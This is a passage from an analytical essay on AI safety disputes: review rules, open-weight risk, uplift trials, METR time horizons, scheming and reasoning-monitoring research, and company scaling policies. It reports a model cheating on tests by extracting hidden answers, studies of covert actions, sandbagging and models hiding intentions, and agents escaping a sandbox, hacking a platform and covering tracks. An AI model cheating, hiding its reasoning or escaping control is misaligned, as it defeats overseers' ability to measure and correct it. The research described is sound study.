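Shevlane reports two more fundamental objections. The first is that authors want reviewers to accept their papers, so they avoid saying anything a reviewer might dispute and write about safe topics such as climate change. The second is that a single paper may be the wrong thing to assess, because most NeurIPS papers improve general methods, and what people eventually do with a method depends on many later papers and products. At ICLR, which also invites ethics statements, one paper warned that machines with general intelligence might escape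 human control. When a reviewer asked about the implications of the paper itself, its authors deleted the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative impact.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) sorted the effects mentioned in 300 of the statements, such as those on privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2021) analysed all 1,898 and found that about 90% of papers discussed their impact instead of declaring the question inapplicable. The average statement was about seven sentences long. The rule made people write something, but these figures cannot show whether it made them think or choose different projects.

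For 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether their paper discussed potential negative effects. The conference still expected such a discussion. The organisers also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who could examine any flagged paper. In 2020 ethics reviewers had examined only papers likely to be accepted. The conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and one in 2021, when it also accepted eight others on condition that the authors revise them.

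One of the eight papers presented a way to identify chess players by their style of play. Reviewers worried that similar methods could identify people in other settings. The authors added a section arguing that chess was a harmless domain in which to study this risk, although their introduction had treated chess as a test for more general tools. The organisers then accepted the paper.

The new rule addressed some of the objections. Authors no longer had to write a separate essay, and reviewers with relevant expertise could help those who felt unqualified. The complaints may not have caused the change, however. Different people organised the 2021 conference, and their predecessors had deliberately left the guidance vague, expecting it to develop with experience.

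The revision, whether or not criticism prompted it, probably improved the reviews but weakened the original requirement. A line on a checklist is easier to satisfy than a page headed "Broader Impact", and outsiders no longer have a separate statement to compare from year to year. The revision also did not address timid authors or the difficulty of judging papers one at a time. Neither version of the rule was likely to stop a dangerous result from being published. OpenAI had delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper because of worries about speeding up progress, and NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award in 2020.

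### Downloadable weights and marginal risk

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train it further, which may remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models likely to arrive soon would be too dangerous to release for download, at least at first, and that developers could get many benefits of openness by other means. The same year, LeCun and many others signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. They held that public access and scrutiny make AI safer and that tight corporate control is dangerous.

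Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offered the two sides a common measure, "marginal risk". This is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly explains eight of the ten steps in making a poison. That sounds alarming, but if a search engine already explains seven, the model has added only one. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst should:

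1. specify who might do what harm, and how;
2. assess the risk that exists without open models;
3. assess the existing defences;
4. present evidence of how much risk the release would add;
5. assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was not good enough to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older tools. They also found that earlier studies had examined different steps and made different assumptions, which explains some of the disagreement between them. The objection about marginal risk is useful because researchers can answer it by experiment, comparing people who have the model with people who have only the older tools.

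The measure doesn't specify what to compare a model with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, mentions two possibilities, closed models and earlier technologies. An open model might do little that a closed model can't, but a great deal that a search engine can't. The choice matters even more when developers release a series of models. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91 and the second largest 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the largest. But the third largest had scored only 6.07, so the last two steps together added 0.84 points, compared with 0.19 for the last step alone. If a developer always compares a new model with the previous release, small increases can add up to a large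 one without any single comparison showing it.

People now often discuss open models in terms of marginal risk, but they measure it less often. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that the concept helps to resolve the debate, but that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. A comparison made at release can also become outdated, since users may later train the model to do something new. The framework recommends the most intensive testing, and an outside audit, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That would be a workable compromise between the positions of 2023.

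Companies have not adopted such a compromise. The Mexican business magazine Expansión reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft have asked governments to avoid broad restrictions on open models, which they say would reduce competition and favour sellers of closed models such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic want stricter common standards for frontier models. Critics see a conflict of interest in this, but the other side has one too. *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, in Tom's Hardware, points out that Nvidia profits from the AI industry's rapid growth. Both sides' claims need to be checked against measurements, and few exist so far.

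### Why the outcomes differed

NeurIPS organisers could impose a compromise rule and revise it a year later, even though authors still disagreed about its purpose. Nobody had that authority over model releases. OpenAI could ask other laboratories to wait, but a company or a pair of students could end the wait for everyone, and when the largest GPT-2 came out, neither side had to admit a mistake. Positions have since hardened so much that LeCun can joke about the episode at his opponents' expense.

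The dispute over releasing model weights produced a shared measure, marginal risk, because Kapoor and colleagues criticized the evidence on how much risk a release adds, which both sides needed. They did not have to settle how much added risk is acceptable, or how to weigh it against the concentration of power that LeCun fears. People who agree on a model's marginal risk can still disagree about whether to release it, but they would know that they were disagreeing about values. They cannot know this while most evaluations lack a baseline.

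## Disputes over how to test whether a model is dangerous

Researchers disagree about marginal risk, which here means whether a language model helps a novice make a virus more than an internet search would. People who worry about misuse point out that the best models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. Sceptics reply that the information is already online, and that much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to learn from text.

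Early experiments did little to settle the matter, because most asked people only to write plans or find information. The few laboratory experiments were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial.

### Do language models help novices in the laboratory?

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a trial at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Each person had to work out alone how to do five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless.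 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a language model.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for the core tasks by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
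| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row compares four people with five, which is too few to show much. Even if language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that interval would mean that the models reduce the chance of success.

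A sceptic will cite the main result because the models made no visible difference to it, and Hong and colleagues chose that measure before they had any data. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. A concerned reader will answer that the group with language models did better on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

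The sceptic is right that nobody found a large effect. For a typical task, the trial makes an increase of more than 2.6 times unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a modest increase from none. The unplanned analysis also deserves less trust than a planned one, because researchers who look for a pattern after the fact often find one. However, the alternative versions of the analysis that Hong and colleagues tried gave similar overall estimates.

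Researchers must also decide how much help is too much. Suppose that 1,000 novices attempt the core tasks with only the internet and 66 succeed, in line with the trial's 6.6%. In the unplanned analysis, the multiplier for these tasks was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. With language models, about 87 would therefore succeed, but the number could be as low as 46 or as high as 155. Real numbers would be much lower, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials. Someone who thinks a single success could start a pandemic would not consider an increase of 21 modest. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful help. Without one, both sides could say that even a much larger trial supported their view.

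The trial corrected the forecasters, who had expected language models to more than double the success rate and had overestimated how well both groups would do. But growing cells proved easier than expected, even though biologists usually learn it from a mentor.

These results apply to mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, particularly because novices may become better at using the models. Citing the trial as evidence that a 2026 model is safe is therefore guesswork.

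### How long a task can a model complete?

Biologists can compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Choosing what to measure is harder when the worry is that a model could do dangerous work by itself. METR uses a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone.

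METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes.

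On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software should have chosen the *h* and *β* that best matched the data, but it also penalized large values of *β*, which made the fitted curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

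METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, explains the mistake but does not say who found it. The correction is therefore evidence that METR will publish a change that makes its own figures look worse, but not that outside critics caused the change.

Barry also showed that other reasonable choices matter more than the mistake did. In one test, he pretended that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the real failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower and moved the 50% point to longer tasks. When he left out the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon fell to about 7 hours. The mix of tasks in the collection often changes the horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

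Outsiders can find such problems too, because METR publishes its code and much of its data. In a LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an analyst refitted the data with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The analyst claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because METR had calculated the chance of success at a task of typical difficulty instead of averaging over easy and hard ones. People who work with METR replied that its curve is already fitted to every attempt at every task, so it is closer to the average. The analyst conceded that the description of METR's method had been wrong, and refitted the model to older data that a reply had pointed out. In the same discussion, a statistician who works with METR misreported the direction of his own results until a reader noticed.

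The exchange corrected errors quickly on both sides, but it did not produce agreement on the number. For one recent model, METR put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes and the analyst put it at about 5 minutes, while the statistician's own method gave recent models roughly twice METR's figures. The statistician suspected that the analyst had mixed measured task times with estimated ones. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing more people on the long tasks would be expensive, but it would settle part of the dispute.

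Other critics wanted more tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. It may not have been responding to this criticism, since it drew attention to its new tasks of eight hours or more rather than those of one to four hours, and models were completing so many of the old tasks that it would have needed longer ones anyway. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, models had nearly exhausted the new collection as well.

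Critics and METR agree on much of this. *Against the METR graph*, published in the newsletter Transformer, called the tasks contrived and unrealistic but acknowledged that METR had been open about that. One of the measure's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. The two sides disagree about whether the long-run trend holds despite these faults, but they analyse the same data, which at least gives their dispute a common basis.

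### When the model cheats

METR ran into a larger problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what hidden tests would check. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

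How should METR score these attempts? Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. For Sol, the same three rules gave very different time horizons:

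| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The scoring rule alone changes the result about 24-fold, while the mistake METR corrected in March changed recent results by at most a fifth.

None of these rules gives safety researchers exactly the measurement they want. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives a model that found the answer the same credit as one that did the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends beyond five years of full-time work.

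METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it could not have chosen that rule to suit this result. It also published all three figures, which lets readers see how much depends on the choice of rule, but it did not consider any of them robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is a weak reason for reassurance about a new model, because safety tests most need to catch models that depart from it.

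The cheating was also a finding, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules. METR cautions that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A fair comparison of two models would therefore require giving both the same instructions.

### Are models scheming, or do researchers read too much into them?

Some researchers study whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. The critics work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, so they can't easily be dismissed as outsiders who think safety is unimportant.

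Researchers had reported some impressive conversations with apes. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had hoped would learn to form sentences, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated the teacher's. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and on describing what an animal did, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

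Each of these mistakes is easy to make with a language model. Suppose a model is told to achieve its goal no matter what, learns that its operators plan to replace it, and tries to copy itself to another computer. The transcript would be alarming, but the model may only have followed an instruction or continued a familiar kind of story. To tell, researchers would need to run controls in which they removed the instruction, removed the planned replacement, or added an equally available action that did not help the model survive, and report how often each behaviour occurred. Calling the behaviour "scheming" from the start assumes an intent that the experiment is supposed to test for.

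A defender of the research could reply that one genuine case is enough to show that something is possible, and that waiting for a complete theory would be unwise if the danger is serious. This is a good reply to the complaint about anecdotes if the claim is only that a model *can* behave in some way. But it doesn't show how often models do so or why, and decisions about whether to release a model usually depend on those questions.

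Some later work is closer to what the critics wanted. In September 2025 Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, across 26 kinds of evaluation. Training OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against such actions reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4%. They also found evidence that recognising a test made models take fewer covert actions, so part of the improvement might not last outside the laboratory.

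The study compared models before and after training, reported rates and used a more neutral term for what it counted. These changes address the complaints in *Lessons from a Chimp*, but the critique probably did not cause them, because the study appeared only about two months later and experiments on this scale take time to plan. Researchers inside the field had their own reasons to want better controls, including the suspicion that models behave well when they detect that they are being watched.

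### Should developers train on a model's reasoning?

Schoen and colleagues could study that suspicion because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this "chain of thought" sometimes reveals a plan to cheat that does not appear in the answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising such plans during training, and reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that too much of this training could teach a model to hide its intentions and continue to cheat.

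In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They described readable reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity to monitor models, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions might affect it. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good results. A grader that cannot see the reasoning cannot directly reward a model for making that reasoning look innocent.

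Training that changes a model's answers may also indirectly change how it reasons. METR trained four models on small sets of examples in which the reasoning itself followed instructions. On tasks different from those in training, the models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a model that controls its reasoning better could also hide more in it. The rate rose even though nobody had penalised these models for revealing bad intentions.

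Researchers also have to decide what it means if a model's reasoning shows no sign of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A critic could fairly ask what evidence would then be reassuring. To answer that, researchers have to test the monitoring itself. METR has begun to do this by giving AI agents a hidden side task along with their ordinary work and checking whether another model detects it. If a monitor reliably catches misbehaviour that researchers have planted, a failure to find any in a new model is stronger evidence that there is none.

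Keeping reasoning out of the grading is closer to a shared standard than most practices in this field. Researchers from rival companies have endorsed the concern behind it, OpenAI says it follows the practice, and METR lists it among the company's good safety practices. But the position paper recommended only that developers consider the effects of their decisions, and it did not forbid any kind of training. If a developer found that grading the reasoning made its models more useful, the paper would not require it to stop or to tell anyone. Outsiders also cannot see what a grader sees unless the company shows them.

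## Disputes over company safety rules and the pace of development

Safety frameworks go further than the position paper on readable reasoning, because in them a company states in advance what it will do if tests find a dangerous ability in one of its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

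### How the first framework worked

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of such abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded half the time at a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.

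Some safeguards applied to releasing a model and others to merely having one, since a model could do harm if somebody stole it or if it escaped during internal use. The procedure during training was as follows:

1. Anthropic would test the model every time its "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements.
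2. If the model reached a warning threshold and the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue.
3. If they were not ready, it would pause training until they were, unless a closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious.

Anthropic set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, the warning comes at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A model that passes a test at 99 units will face its next test at 396, four times as much, and will fail while still well short of 600. This margin depends on the tests being accurate, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

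The policy committed Anthropic to pause whenever it could build models that it could not make safe. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### The objections of 2023 and the defence

A month later, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), by a contributor to AI standards bodies, compared this policy with risk management in other dangerous industries. Simeon_c pointed out that the US nuclear regulator requires a reactor design to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic stated no such tolerance. It called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world, a word that could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. If a model did survive, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

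The thresholds had a similar fault. METR's suggested threshold for biological weapons was whether a model would let most people with a life-sciences degree do as well as specialists with PhDs. simeon_c asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could, which can't be answered without a stated risk tolerance.

simeon_c also objected to what the post called the "white knight clause", which lets a company that considers itself responsible drop its restrictions because less responsible competitors are racing ahead. Every company considers itself responsible. Anthropic's version was narrow. It applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

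The policy's defenders acknowledged that it had substantial limits. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea, thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. But in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he agreed that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy without anyone else's consent, and he wanted effective independent oversight.

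In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft the policy, argued that a general call to pause AI gives governments nothing definite to adopt, whereas a scaling policy specifies when to stop and what would allow work to resume. He added that governments find it fairly easy to impose a rule on the last 20% of companies once 80% have accepted it. Replying to simeon_c, he wrote that they both thought the existing policies were insufficient. They disagreed about whether adopting weak policies now would make strong regulation easier later, and simeon_c expected that governments would have too little time to revise a bad first version.

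Both were partly right. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund trace these laws to the companies' own policies. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than the government-enforced pause Hubinger had described. At the start of 2025, a commenter on his post wrote that he no longer saw a likely way to get reasonable policies at 80% of companies in time.

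### What became of the objections

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of the policy with version 3.0. The table compares this version with the first on the points critics had raised.

| Objection | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague thresholds | Defines ASL-3 and promises to define later levels in time | Specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability |
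| No stated risk tolerance | Calls some dangers "unlikely" | Requires a report on the overall level of risk every three to six months |
| No outside enforcement | The board approves changes | Outsiders check procedures every year, but review risk reports only in special cases |
| Exception for responsible companies | Applies in an extreme emergency | Most stronger safeguards depend on what competitors do |

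Anthropic came close to admitting that its critics had been right about thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial had not settled the question either, partly because stronger models were available before such a study could finish.

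Anthropic widened the exception in its safety policy, against the critics' advice. In 2023 it ruled out lowering its safeguards merely because other companies' models were dangerous too. In version 2.0 it allowed itself to lower them if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0 it starts with weaker safeguards and adds the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

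The best-known change concerned when Anthropic would pause development. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 removed this language, but Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse.

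### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge, and what its critics made of it

Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguity of the tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND, for instance, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. A company that stopped until it achieved such security would fall behind less careful ones. Futurism quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

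Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, explained it at more length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had hoped that the old policy would push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and create agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause was never a core goal. He also thought a pause might have backfired, because nobody could yet show that the danger was high and the world would probably have seen it as a false alarm.

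The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would require the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Strict rules can therefore distort the evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky did not consider the old policy a failure. Making a model resist "jailbreaks", prompts that get around its safeguards, required work from many departments with other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as they are without a written requirement. He was less sure about security, where a focus on preventing the theft of model weights may have drawn effort away from duller precautions. Karnofsky was an insider, though one willing to criticise his own side, and his account suggests that a rule can change what a company does even if the company can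 rewrite the rule.

Critics were most concerned about trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast, and that he should hold them to it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, although it had always kept the right to revise the policy. The critics had good grounds for the impression, because the 2023 text included the words "we commit to pause" and one of its drafters had defended it in a piece whose title called such policies pauses.

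In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently break them later. Williams and Freund disliked the revised policy at first but changed their minds after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new reports, which also cover models the company uses only internally. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

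As these critics say, openly withdrawing a promise is better than pretending to keep it. But outsiders learned that Anthropic could withdraw a commitment once it saw how hard it would be to meet, and they will trust its next one less. The public safety goals in version 3.0 avoid this problem because they aren't binding. Anthropic says a later revision, 3.1, makes clearer that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, which leaves the decision entirely to its own judgement.

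It is unclear whether critics prompted any of these changes. In 2023 simeon_c proposed that every scaling policy refer to a second document listing the measures that would actually be sufficient, and that companies promise to adopt them if their competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. However, Karnofsky attributes the revision to design flaws he noticed while helping to run the policy, and METR's original proposal had already discussed competitors who rush ahead. The resemblance shows that simeon_c identified a real problem more than two years before Anthropic restructured its policy, but not that Anthropic was following the advice.

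The frameworks also gave companies a standard for judging each other. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised xAI in July 2025 for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, they were holding it to a practice their own employers followed. A year later, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, argued for more such scrutiny. Huamani reports that he suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep one another honest.

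### Work inside the companies, or ban superintelligence?

Some safety researchers had stopped expecting much from company policies well before version 3.0. In October 2025 Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, promoted a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans) until it could be built safely and the public wanted it. He divided safety researchers into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Some think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible, while others want nobody to race towards it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, but none of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the 2025 statement, although Tegmark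 invited them all.

An OpenAI employee replied that nobody could say which research a ban would cover, because there was no agreed definition of superintelligence. The employee added that a ban would drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark had already answered the first objection: he thought experts could settle the wording after people agreed that they wanted a prohibition, as legislators have done with other laws. He did not address secrecy, which is the harder problem because hidden research would escape the tests and outside criticism that the other safeguards rely on.

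Another commenter, who leaned towards the first camp, complained that supporters of a ban had not explained how a treaty could work while Russia was at war in Europe and relations with China were tense. He also doubted that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, since researchers could learn from models that fell just short of it. This second point is central to the dispute because working inside a company could teach researchers how to make superintelligence safe if weaker models are a good guide to stronger ones, but otherwise it may mainly help the company build superintelligence sooner.

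*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, describes the two camps as two plans, one to stop the race through international agreement and the other to try to make things go well if the race continues. Someone who expects the first plan to fail can still endorse it and work on the second. The post warns that asking people which side they are on could turn a difference in emphasis into a matter of loyalty. One commenter saw a more direct conflict, because people who are confident they can make superintelligence safe have less reason to slow down.

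Much of the discussion of Tegmark's post was about motives. The post suggests that some people in the companies want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first. One commenter dismissed as "fake" a group said to support both strategies. Another objected to treating opponents this way. He had gone through the whole argument for danger with people who understood each step and sincerely rejected some of the steps. They doubted, for example, that it would be hard to build an AI that accepts correction, or that an AI's abilities would rise very suddenly.

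These people were still reading and answering each other, so the field had not split in the sense used here. But someone who thinks an opponent's stated reasons are a cover for ambition has little reason to examine them. There was also some sign of conformity. Tegmark said that an employee of a leading company would have signed the statement if they had not feared the professional consequences. The OpenAI employee encouraged any colleague who agreed with the statement to sign it, and knew of nobody who had suffered for supporting SB 1047, the California safety bill. Both reports may be true, since people can fear a penalty that nobody would impose.

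### The slowdown debate of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, escaped from a secure test environment, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks (The Straits Times, *To slow down or not?*). Anthropic's 2023 policy had listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among its examples of danger. OpenAI had adopted a broadly similar framework within months of that policy, but it did not prevent the breach. Five months before the breach, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had removed its references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a full category of risk in the policy, and Williams and Freund guessed that Anthropic thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

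On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post that went viral. He accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind in August, also warned about AI systems that build better AI systems without human involvement. He argued that nobody knew how to make them safe enough for that.

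Amodei published his essay three days after Coxon's post. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is the scale of harm that his company's first policy had called a catastrophe. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each leading company, and he wanted democratic governments to help companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list the agreements he hoped democracies might reach with countries such as China, from the easiest to the hardest:

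1. a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release, perhaps by a global standards body;
3. a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves;
4. a substantial slowdown of all AI development, or even a pause.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that slowing down alone would only put others in front. Amodei's later call for the others to slow down too rests on the same reasoning, though it may look like a reversal.

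Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed that development should be slower, though Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. He acknowledged that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) are a significant burden, but thought them worthwhile. Days before the essay, OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety requirements. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported deliberate pacing but did not want a few companies to control it.

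Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought each company could look after its own safety. Zuckerberg argued that customers reject models that don't do what they ask and that companies face liability for harm. Meta had delayed a model called Muse from April to September to meet its safety standards. These incentives probably work well for ordinary defects. They work less well for a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Hugging Face was also a bystander, so OpenAI could satisfy its own customers without protecting Hugging Face.

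David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. This is a fair point about the companies that want to slow down, since Altman said they did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin work on safety. But an agreement among them would not bind Meta or a company in China. Senator John Cornyn, who also opposes regulation, wrote that developers were free to slow down but that their competitors would not, which is an argument for coordination, although he did not intend it as one.

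### The charge of self-interest

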